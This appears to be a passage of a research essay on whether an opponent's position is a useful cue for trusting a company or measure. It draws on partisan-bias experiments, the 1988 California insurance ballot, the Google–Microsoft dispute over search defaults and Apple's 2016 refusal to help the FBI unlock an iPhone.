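The best-supported finding is that people judge the same information more favorably when it suits their politics. *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto et al., 2018) combined 51 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.245, equivalent to a difference of about half a standard deviation between two groups of equal size. The figures for liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255) were almost the same, so there is little reason to think that only one political camp will judge an AI company by its enemies. Reactive devaluation has appeared in more than one study and on both sides of the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, and several researchers have found that people believe speakers who argue against their own interest. The experiment with eighty students comes closest to testing the proverb about an enemy's enemy, but it has the least support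 from later work.

Liking someone enough to make phone calls for them is also different from trusting a company. The students did a favour for a man they had just met, minutes after someone had been rude or kind to them in person. Few people have a comparable grievance against a senator or a technology executive. Nobody asked the students whether they thought the supervisor was honest or competent. At most, the result suggests that a company may receive some goodwill from its adversary's enemies, and that this goodwill need not depend on anything the company did.

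How much that goodwill affects opinions probably depends on how closely people pay attention. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, gave students either two or six arguments from a likeable or an unlikeable speaker. Students who expected to discuss the topic later changed their minds more if they read six arguments, and the speaker's likeability made no difference to them. Students who did not expect to discuss it relied on whether they liked the speaker. Most people reading about a dispute over an AI contract are like the students who expected no discussion. A legislator's adviser who has to defend a recommendation the next morning is more like the students who expected one, and should be less easily swayed by who is on each side.

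Results are also harder to interpret when an experiment uses real companies and politicians instead of an invented mayor. *When do sources persuade* (2022) points out that if readers respond differently to the *New York Times* and to a personal blog, the cause could be the newspaper's credibility, its familiarity or something else associated with its name. Partisans also disagree about which newspapers are credible. An experiment that told people a famous entrepreneur had attacked a lab would have the same problem, because a rise in trust in the lab might come from dislike of the entrepreneur or from the impression that a lab worth attacking must be important.

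No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested how a named person's endorsement or attack changes attitudes to an AI company or an AI policy. Surveys, including opinion polls on Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, provide only indirect evidence. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reports that supporters of the Green Party in Germany and of the Democratic Party in the United States were more likely than other parties' supporters to favour all four forms of AI moderation it covered, which included measures for safety and against bias. This pattern matches what the parties' leaders say, so supporters may be following their leaders, or they may have chosen their party because they already held such views. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations because it did not vary the leaders' positions.

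*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2023. People who trusted the government more were more likely to favour regulating AI, and people who trusted AI companies more were less likely to support restrictions. If an unpopular adversary makes a company seem more trustworthy, it might therefore also weaken public support for regulating that company. This is a conjecture, since a correlation between trust and policy views does not show that greater trust in companies would reduce support for regulation, and people who dislike regulation may trust companies for that reason.

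A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could describe one decision by one lab and randomly tell some readers that a politician they dislike had attacked the lab for it, others that the politician had praised it, and the rest nothing about the politician. They could then ask separately whether readers liked the lab, believed its safety claims and wanted regulators to check those claims. The group told nothing about the politician would provide the baseline that Aronson and Cope left out. If readers told of an attack trusted the lab more than that group did, even when they knew that the politician attacked nearly every company, they would be making the kind of mistake Heider's rule predicts.

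## California's 1988 insurance vote, where an opponent's position informed voters

The best evidence for judging by opponents comes from an election on 8 November 1988, when Californians voted on five rival measures to reform insurance. Car insurance premiums in the state had risen 22% in 1986 alone, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Insurance Reform in California*, an account by the sponsors of one of the measures. The legislature had not agreed on a remedy. Insurers spent more than $65 million on the campaign, trial lawyers about $15 million and consumer activists about $2 million. No measure clearly belonged to either major party, so voters could not simply follow their party.

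| Measure | Main backer | Main effect | Insurers' position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 100 | Trial lawyers | Limited rate cuts and a good-driver discount | Against | Failed |
| Proposition 101 | One insurer, Coastal | Cheaper injury cover in return for limits on damages | Divided | Failed |
| Proposition 103 | Consumer activists allied with Ralph Nader | A 20% rate cut and continuing regulation of rates | Against | Passed |
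| Proposition 104 | The insurance industry | No-fault cover, in which drivers claim from their own insurer whoever caused the accident | For | Failed |
| Proposition 106 | The insurance industry | A cap on the share of a payout that lawyers could take | For | Failed |

Voters who wanted cheaper insurance could easily vote against their own interests. Propositions 103 and 104 both promised 20% rate cuts, but 104's cuts applied only to certain kinds of coverage and only for two years. Under the state constitution, if two conflicting measures pass, the one with more votes prevails, and the insurers had written 104 to conflict with 103. Someone who voted for both might have helped to cancel 103, the stronger measure. Voters who knew that the insurers were promoting 104 and fighting 103 had a quick way to avoid that mistake.

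### Lupia's exit poll

In *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (1994), the political scientist Arthur Lupia tested whether knowing the insurance industry's position could substitute for knowing the measures themselves. He surveyed voters as they left the polls, asking which of the five measures would introduce no-fault insurance, give good drivers a discount, limit lawyers' fees or ban redlining, the practice of penalising people for where they live. He also asked where the insurance industry stood.

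Lupia then compared three groups of voters: those who knew a lot about the measures and knew the insurers' position, those who knew little about the measures but knew the insurers' position, and those who knew neither. On every measure, poorly informed voters who knew the insurers' position voted within 2.5 percentage points of the well-informed group. Voters who knew neither differed from the well-informed group by about 8 points on Proposition 101 and 49 points on Proposition 103.

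Knowing facts about the measures did not fully substitute for knowing the insurers' position. Voters who did well on the factual questions but did not know where the insurers stood differed from the best-informed group by 20 points on Proposition 100 and 26 points on Proposition 106.

A later reanalysis of Lupia's data found a fault in how he scored knowledge. Voters had 20 boxes, one for each of the four policies under each of the five measures. Lupia gave a point for every box they correctly ticked and every box they correctly left blank. Thirteen of the boxes should have been blank, and 10 points were enough to count as well informed, so a voter who skipped every question could have qualified with 13, while one who ticked "don't know" throughout scored zero. In a simulation, 56% of voters who guessed at random, but avoided absurd answers, counted as well informed, compared with 71% of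 the real voters.

The corrected scale adds a point for each right tick, subtracts one for each wrong tick and ignores blanks. With a threshold of 2 points, half of the real voters count as well informed, and a guesser has a 5% chance of reaching it. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between poorly informed voters and well-informed voters who knew the insurers' position.

| Measure | Original scale, knew the insurers' position | Original scale, did not know it | Corrected scale, knew the insurers' position | Corrected scale, did not know it |
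|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 100 | 0.5 | 27.8 | 8.4 | 31.5 |
| Proposition 101 | 2.4 | 7.7 | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Proposition 103 | 0.6 | 49.4 | 3.4 | 35.8 |
| Proposition 104 | 0.0 | 17.8 | 6.4 | 17.8 |
| Proposition 106 | 2.0 | 34.8 | 8.4 | 35.2 |

The match is no longer nearly perfect, but the pattern remains. The gaps are about 3 to 8 points with the cue and about 11 to 36 without it. The result is less stable with a stricter threshold of 3 points. At that threshold, poorly informed voters with the cue were 10 points from the best-informed group on Proposition 103, while voters who knew the facts but not the cue were 7 points away.

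The correction leaves other problems. Lupia's questions tested whether voters knew which measure contained which policy. Someone could answer them all without knowing how no-fault insurance would affect premiums, so his well-informed group may have been only slightly better informed than the others. He also could not assign the cue at random. People who knew the insurers' position may have followed the campaign more closely, or resented insurers for longer, and might have voted the same way even without knowing it.

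A more awkward possibility is that voters acted out of resentment. Those who knew the insurers' position tended to vote against it on all five measures, although the tendency was statistically significant on only three. They may have worked out that they would gain from the insurers' losses, but Heider's rule of signs predicts the same votes from people who simply disliked the insurers, and the poll cannot separate the two explanations. If well-informed voters were also voting out of anger, then matching them was no sign of good judgement.

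### A test against voters' own wishes

Lupia assumed that well-informed voters had chosen correctly. Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins (2010), in *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, instead compared people's votes with what they said they wanted. On election day in 2008, they interviewed 1,002 voters at 13 polling places in San Diego about Proposition 7, which would have required California's utilities to generate half their power from renewable sources by 2025.

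Early in the interview, interviewers asked each voter whether they favoured a substantial increase in renewable energy even if electricity cost more, and about eight minutes later asked how they had voted. They also tested whether voters knew two facts about the measure and knew that the gas and electric companies opposed it.

Like Lupia, Burnett and colleagues found that people who knew the opponents' position voted much like people who knew the facts. But people who knew neither also voted much the same way. Among supporters of renewable energy, their statistical model predicted a yes vote from 77% of those who knew only the utilities' position, 62% of those who answered everything correctly and 65% of those who knew nothing. Among people who did not favour renewable energy, it predicted a no vote from 90%, 79% and 88% of the same three groups. None of these differences was statistically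 significant.

Only 17 people answered everything correctly, so the estimates are imprecise. The 12-point difference between supporters who knew only the utilities' position and those who knew nothing is in the direction Lupia would expect. But supporters who knew the utilities' position and one fact about the measure did slightly worse than those who knew nothing. A modest benefit from the cue is still possible, but nothing in the results suggests gaps as large as those of 1988.

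Another weakness is that the study's benchmark counts the 36% of renewable energy supporters who voted against Proposition 7 as having voted inconsistently. Some may have liked the goal but thought the measure badly designed, as Burnett and colleagues acknowledge. Others may have voted no as a precaution because the proposal was complicated. Voters may also have used the cue but forgotten it by the time of the interview.

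In 2008, supporters of renewable energy could learn most of what they needed to know from the ballot, which described Proposition 7 under the heading "Renewable energy generation". In 1988, several measures promised cheaper insurance, so voters who wanted it still had to work out which to choose. An opponent's position is probably most useful when rival proposals sound alike.

### When a listener can learn from a speaker

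McCubbins had earlier worked with Lupia on a theory of when such cues succeed. *Models from The Democratic Dilemma* (Lupia 2004), a set of slides on their 1998 book, describes a voter choosing between two options and a speaker who tells her whether one is better or worse. The speaker may lie, and the voter is unsure whether he shares her interests and whether he knows which option is better.

A voter with nothing else to go on can learn from an adviser only if she thinks he probably shares her interests and may know something she doesn't. Suppose she starts out undecided and is certain that he knows the answer. If there is an 80% chance that he shares her interests, his advice has an 80% chance of being right, but if that chance is 50%, his advice is no better than a coin toss.

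Outside forces can give listeners reason to believe a speaker whose motives they doubt. He may face a penalty for lying, someone may check what he says, or speaking may take so much effort or money that he would not bother unless the outcome mattered to him. Jurors can believe a witness they have never met because cross-examination may expose a lie and perjury is a crime.

Lupia and McCubbins tested the theory by paying people a dollar for each coin toss they predicted correctly. An adviser told them "heads" or "tails", and hidden die rolls determined whether the adviser knew the result and whether he earned money when they were right or when they were wrong. In some rounds the experimenters added verification, penalties for lying or a charge for giving advice. Lupia reports that people chose well in a range of conditions without knowing the details. In a related telephone survey of 1,464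 people, some heard that a talk-show host, Rush Limbaugh or Phil Donahue, supported or opposed spending more on prisons. Lupia concludes that a host's influence depended on whether listeners thought he knew the subject and usually agreed with them, and that sharing his ideology mattered only by affecting those two beliefs.

Voters in 1988 could learn from the insurers because they had more than the insurers' words to go on. The theory seems to rule out learning from an adversary's words alone. If voters always did the opposite of what insurers advised, insurers would advise the opposite of what they wanted, and their advice would again be worthless.

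Voters knew what the insurers wanted. Proposition 103 would cut premiums, the insurers' income, by a fifth. After the vote, the general counsel of State Farm, a large insurer, told the Los Angeles Times, "When your business is threatened, clearly, you can't just sit by" (*Proposition Losers Willing to Try Costly Process Again*). Insurers also had the claims and pricing data to work out what each measure would cost them.

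The insurers' spending showed how much they cared. A week before the vote, the mainstream industry had raised $57.3 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$130 Million Spent on Ballot Issues*. An industry that secretly welcomed Proposition 103 would hardly have paid for a campaign that might defeat it. The polls suggest that the spending also won votes, though Nader had predicted it would "boomerang". A late Field Poll had 103 ahead by 49% to 37%, with 14% undecided, and it passed by 51% to 49%. If the poll was accurate, nearly all the late movement was towards no, though some of those voters may simply have been wary of a complicated measure.

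Campaigns also had to report their contributors to the state, so journalists could verify who was paying. Penalties for misleading voters were much weaker. The cue was therefore informative mainly because voters knew the opponent's motive, the opponent had expert knowledge, and its spending was visible.

The insurers also supported some measures and opposed others. California's governor, George Deukmejian, urged a no vote on all five, so knowing his position could not help voters choose between them. The industry's position was less clear on Proposition 101, whose backer, Harry Miller, was an insurance executive who sold policies mainly to high-risk drivers and believed no-fault insurance would hurt his business. A voter who thought of the insurers as one group would have missed this split. The cue made the least difference on that measure, but 87% of voters rejected it, which left little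 room for groups of voters to differ.

### Disguised sponsors

Insurers knew that their open support would lose a measure votes. Their campaign spokesman called the industry "certainly one of the most unpopular in the state". In the last days of the campaign, registered Democrats received a "California Democratic Voter Manual" that recommended the party's candidates along with the insurers' positions on the insurance measures. The Los Angeles Times' *Slate Mailers* reported that the insurers had paid for the manual, and that its only clue to this was the street address of their campaign headquarters. Republicans received a mailing presented as Deukmejian's official recommendations. It reported his opposition to Propositions 100 and 103 but left out his opposition to the measures the insurers supported.

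Another mailing reversed the cue by presenting Proposition 103, which insurers opposed, as good for them. Ten insurers helped pay for more than 200,000 leaflets sent to homes in South Los Angeles, where Propositions 100 and 103 were popular. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Allegations of Fake Mailings Arise in High-Priced Insurance Contests*, the leaflet also opposed the industry's own measures, apparently to seem impartial, and claimed that 103 would "benefit mostly insurance companies". A reader who distrusted insurers and believed the leaflet would have voted against 103, as the insurers wished. The man who prepared the material denied knowing that insurers were funding it.

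The insurers' opponents also used committee names that hid their backers. The trial lawyers' committee for Proposition 100 called itself the "Consumer Insurance Reform Coalition", although the Los Angeles Times' *Prop. 100 Backers Change Their Name* reported that lawyers had supplied at least 72% of its money. After the insurers complained, the committee chose a longer name that mentioned a "legal" coalition but still not trial lawyers. Miller's companies provided more than 93% of the early money for "Consumers for Lower Auto Insurance Rates", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Maverick Funds Insurance Measure* (1988).

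Insurers' position becomes a much weaker cue even if disguises mislead only a minority of voters. Suppose, with invented figures, that insurers oppose 90% of measures that would lower premiums and 10% of measures that would not. A voter who is 50% confident that a measure would lower premiums should become 90% confident after correctly learning that insurers oppose it. Now suppose disguises lead a third of voters to believe the reverse of the insurers' true position. A voter who believes insurers oppose the measure, but can't tell whether she has been misled, should be only 63% confident, because the likelihood ratio falls from 9 to about 1.7.

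In his doctoral dissertation, *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes* (1991), Lupia showed that rational voters who lack credible cues may choose the option that leads to the outcome they like least, which gives wealthy interests a way to manipulate the vote. Many voters in 1988 identified the insurers' side despite the disguises, but the large gaps in Lupia's poll were among those who did not.

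Disclosure rules can protect the cue by making funders' names public. In the same election, Californians passed Proposition 105, which required initiative advertisements to name their major funders. The Los Angeles Times' *What's in a Name?* reported that the courts later struck it down because it combined unrelated subjects. Twenty years later, the official voter guide's arguments against Proposition 7 carried the names of taxpayer and small-business groups but not those of the major utilities, two of which had each spent more than $13.5 million. Burnett and colleagues proposed printing each side's three largest funders on the ballot. Naming funders would also suit campaign advertising by groups that AI companies fund. Burnett and colleagues noted that funders could avoid being listed by waiting to give until the state had printed the ballots, 60 to 70 days before an election, and that voters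 may learn little from a funder's name. The main backer of Proposition 7 was Peter Sperling, a billionaire whose family wealth came from the University of Phoenix, and voters could not easily tell what he stood to gain.

### The measure and the people behind it

A voter who used the insurers' opposition to judge Proposition 103 had to believe that insurers could predict its effects, that they would fight a measure that reduced their income, and that policyholders would gain what insurers lost. None of these beliefs concerns the honesty of Nader or his allies. To conclude that the measure's supporters deserved trust, the voter would also have had to believe that dishonest or self-interested people rarely propose measures that insurers oppose.

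The trial lawyers' Proposition 100 was a counterexample on the same ballot. It would have cut rates, and insurers fought it as well as Proposition 103, but the lawyers had their own income to protect and used a consumer label to obscure that interest. Despite the insurers' opposition, Proposition 100 lost by 59% to 41%, according to Ballotpedia's *California 1988 ballot measures*. In a statistical model of Lupia's data, among voters who scored zero on the factual questions, knowing that insurers opposed 100 multiplied the odds of a yes vote by about 13. Knowing where the trial lawyers stood divided those odds by about 11, almost cancelling the effect. The model predicts individual votes poorly, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that voters took both interests into account.

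The insurers' hostility also did not show that Proposition 103 was wise. After the vote, the Los Angeles Times commentary *Head-On Voter Collision Totals Special Interests* welcomed the defeat of special interests but called the measure "still bad policy", because it cut premiums without addressing the claims and legal fees that helped drive them up. Insurers had warned that the cuts would bankrupt many companies. If they were right, policyholders would not have gained everything the insurers lost, and the voter's third premise would have been false.

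Voters also had an advantage that people judging a company lack, because the text of Proposition 103 would be the same after the election whatever its supporters were like. Walter Zelman of California Common Cause, which campaigned for limits on political spending, explained why courts resisted such limits for ballot measures: "you can't corrupt a ballot measure. It is there in print." A company can change its policies once it has won the public's trust, so even an opponent's accurate account of what the company is doing now may reveal little about what it will do later.

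## Google as Microsoft's opponent

As it grew, Google reversed its position on setting a default search engine in web browsers. In 2005 its lawyers warned Microsoft that doing so would harm competition, because few people ever change the setting. Google later paid Apple, Mozilla and others more than $26 billion a year to make its own search engine the default. Long before those payments became public, many people in the technology industry had come to like Google, partly because it seemed like the company that might beat Microsoft.

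### Goodwill from Microsoft's bad name

Microsoft had given people reasons to distrust it. In the 1990s it bundled its browser, Internet Explorer, with Windows, and the market share of Netscape, a competing browser, fell into single digits. In 2001 a federal appeals court held that Microsoft had illegally maintained its monopoly in PC operating systems, partly by shutting Netscape out of the easiest ways to reach users, such as having computer makers install it. The court also threw out an order to split Microsoft in two, so the company was still whole and dominant when Google became popular.

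When Google filed to go public in April 2004, its founders, Page and Brin, told investors in *An owners manual for Google's shareholders* that Google was "not a conventional company". In a passage that the web page *Google on Not Being Evil* reprints, they wrote "Don't be evil" and said that Google would do better in the long run by doing good, even if it gave up some short-term gains. They also said that Google took no payment for search results or for inclusion in them. Outsiders could check the claim about payment, but the promise to do good was too vague to test.

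The admiration was partly for Google itself and partly a result of resentment of Microsoft. Powazek, in *Why Google and the Company's Motto*, a newspaper column from the following month, called both the company and the motto cool. Rivlin (2005), in *Relax, Bill Gates; It's Google's Turn as the Villain*, wrote that Silicon Valley had for years "hungered for a company mighty enough to best Microsoft". The 4brad blog post *Google is the new Microsoft* observed that people there hated Microsoft both for the bad things it had done and for being number one. MIT Technology Review's *What's Next for Google* (2005) described Google as possibly the next Netscape, a promising company that Microsoft might crush.

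The sympathy was never universal, and it faded as Google grew. Rivlin's article was mainly about people in Silicon Valley who had begun to fear Google, and Search Engine Watch's *Google As The New Evil Microsoft* (2005) traced that theme back to at least 2002. The Spectator (2005) summed up both companies' business plans as "world domination". The 4brad post had predicted that people would distrust Google more than it deserved while it was dominant. If so, the public's suspicion depended on Google's size, much as its earlier goodwill had.

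### The complaint about Internet Explorer 7

In July 2005 Microsoft was about to add a search box to its browser. David Drummond, a Google lawyer, objected in Google's *Issues Related to Bundling MSN Search with Internet Explorer 7.0 and Longhorn* (2005), a letter to Microsoft's general counsel, Brad Smith. Microsoft had given Google six days to accept its terms. The box would copy the search setting from older versions of the browser. That setting was Microsoft's own MSN Search unless the user had changed it, and very few users knew the setting existed. "As you know, most end users do not change defaults," Drummond wrote. If a user did pick another search engine from the menu, the browser would go back to the original one the next time it started. Drummond proposed that the browser instead ask people to choose a search engine when they first used the box, and he hinted at legal action.

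The quarrel became public the following May, when *New Microsoft Browser Raises Google's Hackles* (Lohr, 2006) reported that Google had raised its concerns with the Justice Department and the European Commission. Search Engine Watch's *Microsoft's IE 7 Serve Unfair Advantage Over Google & Yahoo?* quoted Marissa Mayer, a Google executive, as saying, "We believe users should choose." Microsoft answered that people could easily change the setting. A Microsoft manager said in CNNMoney's *Google searches for Microsoft limits* (2006) that, whatever had happened in the past, the guiding principle was "that the user is in control".

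Commentators judged Google's complaint by Microsoft's past. MediaPost's *Google Takes MSN Rivalry To Washington* retold what had happened to Netscape and said Google's worries had "a solid basis in dot-com history". When Google complained about Windows again in 2007, prosecutors from several states said the complaint resembled the one Netscape had made before the government sued Microsoft in 1998. This history was reasonable evidence about Microsoft, since a company that has used Windows against one competitor may well do it to another. But it gave no indication of what Google would do with a default of its own.

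There was already some evidence on that question, because the search boxes in two competing browsers, Firefox and Opera, sent people to Google. Search Engine Journal collected the reactions of bloggers, one of whom said that Google had "bought their way into the default position" with a revenue-sharing deal. The Register's *Google accuses Microsoft on IE7 search* (2006) carried the subheading "Pot calls kettle mucky". As Charny (2006), in *Microsoft, Yahoo Take a Swipe at Google*, pointed out, some of the people making this charge worked for Microsoft and Yahoo. They had an obvious interest in making it, and they were right about Firefox. (Yahoo, according to CNNMoney, had itself objected to Microsoft's plans the year before.)

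Google could answer that Drummond had limited his demand to "monopoly products such as the Windows OS or the IE browser", and Firefox was not one. Antitrust law makes the same distinction, because a deal that is harmless when a small company makes it can shut out competitors when a monopolist does. A company could therefore honestly object to Microsoft's default while paying to be the default in Firefox. But no one could tell whether Google held this view on principle until Google itself became dominant.

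Within two weeks of Lohr's article, Charny (2006) reported in *U.S. Deflects Antitrust Concerns About Microsoft IE7 Browser* that the Justice Department saw nothing wrong with the default, despite the complaint.

### The companies change places

In 2008 Google and Microsoft each sought a deal with Yahoo, and each thought only the other's deal was bad for competition, which shows how closely their objections followed their interests. When Microsoft offered to buy Yahoo in February, Google's chief legal officer asked whether Microsoft would now seek "the same sort of inappropriate and illegal influence" over the internet (Woody, 2008, *Google: Will Microsoft monopolize the Internet?*). Later that year Google arranged an advertising partnership with Yahoo. Microsoft told a congressional subcommittee that this would join a company with about 70% of search advertising to its main rival, and Google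 gave up the deal when the Justice Department prepared to sue.

By 2009 Google handled 80% of American search queries. That February, Google called the browser market "still largely uncompetitive" in *Browsers powered by user choice* (2009). A reader commented underneath that Internet Explorer's share of browsers looked much like Google's share of search, a market that Google called competitive. Applying an objection to whoever makes it, as this reader did, is a good way to test whether it rests on principle.

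Microsoft made its first formal antitrust complaint against another company two years later. Microsoft's *Adding our Voice to Concerns about Search in Europe* (2011) told the European Commission and the public that Google:

- restricted other search engines' access to YouTube;
- stopped Windows phones from running a full YouTube app;
- sought exclusive rights to search "orphan" books, whose copyright holders nobody can find;
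- prevented advertisers from using their campaign data on other companies' platforms;
- barred leading European websites by contract from offering competing search boxes;
- made prominent advertisements more expensive for would-be competitors.

Microsoft admitted the irony, having spent more than a decade as a target of the same Commission. It was also open about its motive, saying in another post that Google's practices made it harder for Microsoft "to gain search volume".

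Microsoft also backed FairSearch, a coalition of Google's competitors that lobbied regulators. In 2012 Microsoft launched an advertising campaign called "Scroogled", which first targeted Google's decision to charge merchants for listings in its shopping results. The criticism was fair, because the new policy was hard to reconcile with what Google's founders had written about payment for inclusion.

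In 2016 Google and Microsoft agreed to withdraw their regulatory complaints against each other, but Google kept paying to be the default search engine. According to the government's filing in a later case, available as HackerNoon's *Google's Monopoly*, the share of Google's queries from paid distribution deals rose from 48% in 2014 to 57% in 2016 and 61% in 2017. Anyone who took Microsoft's silence as a sign that Google was behaving better would have been misled.

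### The ruling of August 2024

The Justice Department sued Google in 2020. On 5 August 2024, after a nine-week trial, Judge Amit Mehta held that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements that appear beside search results. The court found that Google's deals to be the default search engine closed off roughly half the search market to competitors, according to the department's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026). Data on what users type and click helps improve search results. Better results attract more users and advertising revenue, some of which can pay for more default deals. Competitors without these deals lacked the user data to improve their results, and so could not attract more users.

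Drummond's letter was evidence at the trial, where government lawyers questioned Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about it. Courthouse News described the concerns Google had raised in 2005 as "nearly identical" to the government's case against it. Microsoft had told the press in 2006 that the user was in control, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that the idea that users had a choice was "complete bogus", and that only defaults changed people's behaviour. Both companies' views of defaults changed according to which of them was benefiting.

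The effect of defaults is harder to measure than either company suggested. A 2007 Google study found that people with Google as their home page did 50% more searches on Google than others, but people who already liked Google were probably more likely to choose it as their home page. Mehta noted that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had 80% of searches on Edge, the browser that replaced Internet Explorer, according to OPB's *Google loses massive antitrust case over its search dominance* (2024). That figure has the same weakness, since many people who prefer Google have presumably left Edge for another browser. A Google employee who looked at Edge in 2016 wondered whether Bing's share there came from the "tyranny of the default" or real loyalty to Bing. Reason's *Federal Court Rules That Google Illegally Maintained a Monopoly* (2024) raised the objection that many Windows users choose Google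 even though Bing is the default. Mehta accepted that Google was widely regarded as the best search engine in the country, but he found its deals illegal because they kept competitors from improving.

In September 2025 Mehta barred Google from making exclusive distribution deals and ordered it to share some of its search data and results with competitors. He did not make Google sell its Chrome browser, and he let it keep paying Apple for placement. According to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026), the remedies took effect on 3 February 2026. It reports that in late May Google did not yet have to hand over any data because a technical committee had not settled the terms.

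Both sides have appealed. Google says that it won "fair and square" and that Apple and Mozilla "sensibly chose" the best search engine for their users, MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict* reported. The Justice Department wants the appeals court to reconsider whether to ban payments for defaults, since Google can still outbid everyone with profits from its monopoly. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported that the two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026. As of 21 October the court had not scheduled one, so Mehta's ruling stands for now but could be overturned.

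### What Microsoft's complaints were worth

Microsoft would probably have complained about Google's contracts whether or not they harmed competition, so the complaint alone was very weak evidence that they did. But Microsoft's motive didn't show that the charge was false. The details of the complaint were more useful, because Microsoft had described particular contract terms and officials could demand to see the contracts. Anyone who dismissed the 2011 complaint because of who was behind it would have missed the charge about exclusive search boxes, which came closest to what Mehta later found illegal. The match isn't exact, because Microsoft was complaining about European websites and Mehta ruled on American deals covering browsers and phones. The European Commission fined Google €1.49 billion in 2019 over closely related contracts with websites, but an EU court annulled that decision in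 2024. Being right about exclusivity also doesn't make Microsoft right about YouTube or advertising prices, so those charges need checking separately, as do the individual charges made by critics of OpenAI whom rivals are said to fund.

People who distrust Microsoft can also look for the same argument from someone who doesn't run a search engine. The American Antitrust Institute, an advocacy group, asked the appeals court to uphold the ruling and prohibit payments for defaults (*AAI Urges DC Circuit to Affirm Google's Liability but Strengthen Remedy*, 2026).

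Google's defenders can fairly reply that it was only partly like Microsoft. Microsoft put its browser into an operating system that computer makers could hardly do without, while Google had to persuade companies that could turn it down, as Mozilla did in 2014 when it made Yahoo the default search engine in Firefox. Google was also unusually open in some ways. In *Why Googlers should read Anil Dash’s post*, Cutts, then a Google employee, wrote that he was proud that Google sent the copyright removal requests it received to Chilling Effects, a public archive where outsiders could see who had asked for what to be removed.

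These differences don't extend to everything Google did. In 2020 it amended its agreements with Android phone makers to forbid them from encouraging users to change the default search engine. According to the Justice Department's brief, which cites Mehta's findings, Google also continued to destroy employees' internal messages for years after it had a legal duty to keep them, though Mehta imposed no sanction for this. In his 2005 letter, Drummond had asked Microsoft to keep all its records about tying search to its products.

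## Apple's refusal to unlock an iPhone for the FBI

Google benefited from Microsoft's bad reputation before anyone could see how Google would behave as a monopolist. Similarly, Apple's reputation for privacy owes a good deal to its dispute with the FBI, in which it publicly opposed a court order to help unlock an iPhone. The public learned more about Apple from this than it would have from a rival's complaints, because opposing a court order is risky. But many people drew a broader conclusion about Apple than the dispute could support.

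### The order and Apple's answer

On 2 December 2015 Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and died in a shoot-out with police the same day. The FBI found an iPhone 5C issued to Farook by his employer, the county health department. It had a warrant and the employer's consent to search the phone, but it didn't have the passcode. Apple's software slowed repeated guesses, and if Farook had turned on auto-erase, ten wrong guesses would make the contents permanently unreadable.

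On 16 February 2016 a magistrate judge, Sheri Pym, signed the US District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search*. It required Apple to provide software that would do three things on Farook's phone:

- disable auto-erase;
- let the FBI submit passcodes electronically instead of typing them;
- remove the delays that Apple's software added between guesses.

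The phone's hardware took about 80 milliseconds to check a guess. With the other obstacles gone, a computer could try all 10,000 four-digit codes in under 15 minutes and all one million six-digit codes in about 22 hours. The FBI could not write the software itself, because iPhones run only software that Apple has signed. Under the order, the software would work only on that phone, and Apple could keep both the phone and the software on its own premises while the FBI sent in guesses remotely.

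Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, answered the same day in Apple's *A Message to Our Customers* (2016). He called the software a backdoor that Apple considered "too dangerous to create", because anyone who obtained the technique could use it on other iPhones. The government was relying on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their other decisions. Cook objected to the precedent, arguing that if the government could use the Act to make Apple write this software, it could also make Apple write software that intercepted messages or turned on a phone's microphone. He wrote that he believed the FBI's intentions were good, and he did not ask customers to judge Apple by its opponent.

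Three days later, in *Motion to Compel Apple Inc. to Comply*, Justice Department lawyers Decker, Donahue and colleagues (2016) attributed the refusal to Apple's "concern for its business model and public brand marketing strategy". They pointed out that Apple had obeyed many earlier orders to extract data from older iPhones and had begun to object only the year before. They also quoted a web page on which Apple told customers that, unlike its competitors, it could not bypass their passcodes. They responded to the worry about misuse by saying that Apple could destroy the program afterwards. Their answer to the worry about precedent was weaker. They said only that the program would not apply to other devices "without lawful court orders", and prosecutors could seek more of those orders.

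Apple's legal objection had substance, whatever the company's motive. In a separate iPhone case in Brooklyn, another magistrate judge, Orenstein (2016), concluded that the government had not shown that the Act permitted such an order. Some evidence also suggests that Apple did not seek a public fight. The New York Times, as quoted by a reader in the forum thread *Tim Cook* (mirimir, 2016), reported from anonymous sources that Apple had asked the FBI to apply for the order under seal, but the government made it public.

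People could have judged the dispute by who took each side. The American Civil Liberties Union filed a brief supporting Apple (ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae*, 2016), while Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, called for a boycott of the company. A Pew Research Center poll that month found that 51% of Americans thought Apple should unlock the phone and 38% thought it should not. Republicans and Democrats gave almost the same answers, which suggests that few people were simply siding against a political enemy. A Reuters/Ipsos poll found 46% on Apple's side and 35% against, but its question included Apple's reasons for refusing. Many people had probably not settled on a view, and hearing those reasons may have moved some of them.

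### What the FBI was after

On 21 March, the day before a scheduled hearing, the government told the court that an outside party had shown the FBI a possible way into the phone. A week later the government said it had worked, and Pym cancelled her order and denied both sides' motions as moot (*Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order*, 2016). No court had decided whether Apple had to obey. The Los Angeles Times' *Race to unlock San Bernardino shooter's iPhone was delayed* (2018) reported that the phone held only work information and nothing about the plot.

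The FBI had told Congress and the court that it needed Apple's help. The US Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018) found that this was true when officials said it, because nobody at the FBI could yet open the phone. But the FBI had not looked everywhere. The chief of a unit that mostly handled national security work knew that one of his vendors was almost 90% of the way to a solution. He began contacting vendors only after a managers' meeting on 11 February, five days before the court order. The vendor demonstrated its method on 20 March. (The FBI later said the vendor had developed the method without prompting, which contradicted the unit chief's testimony.)

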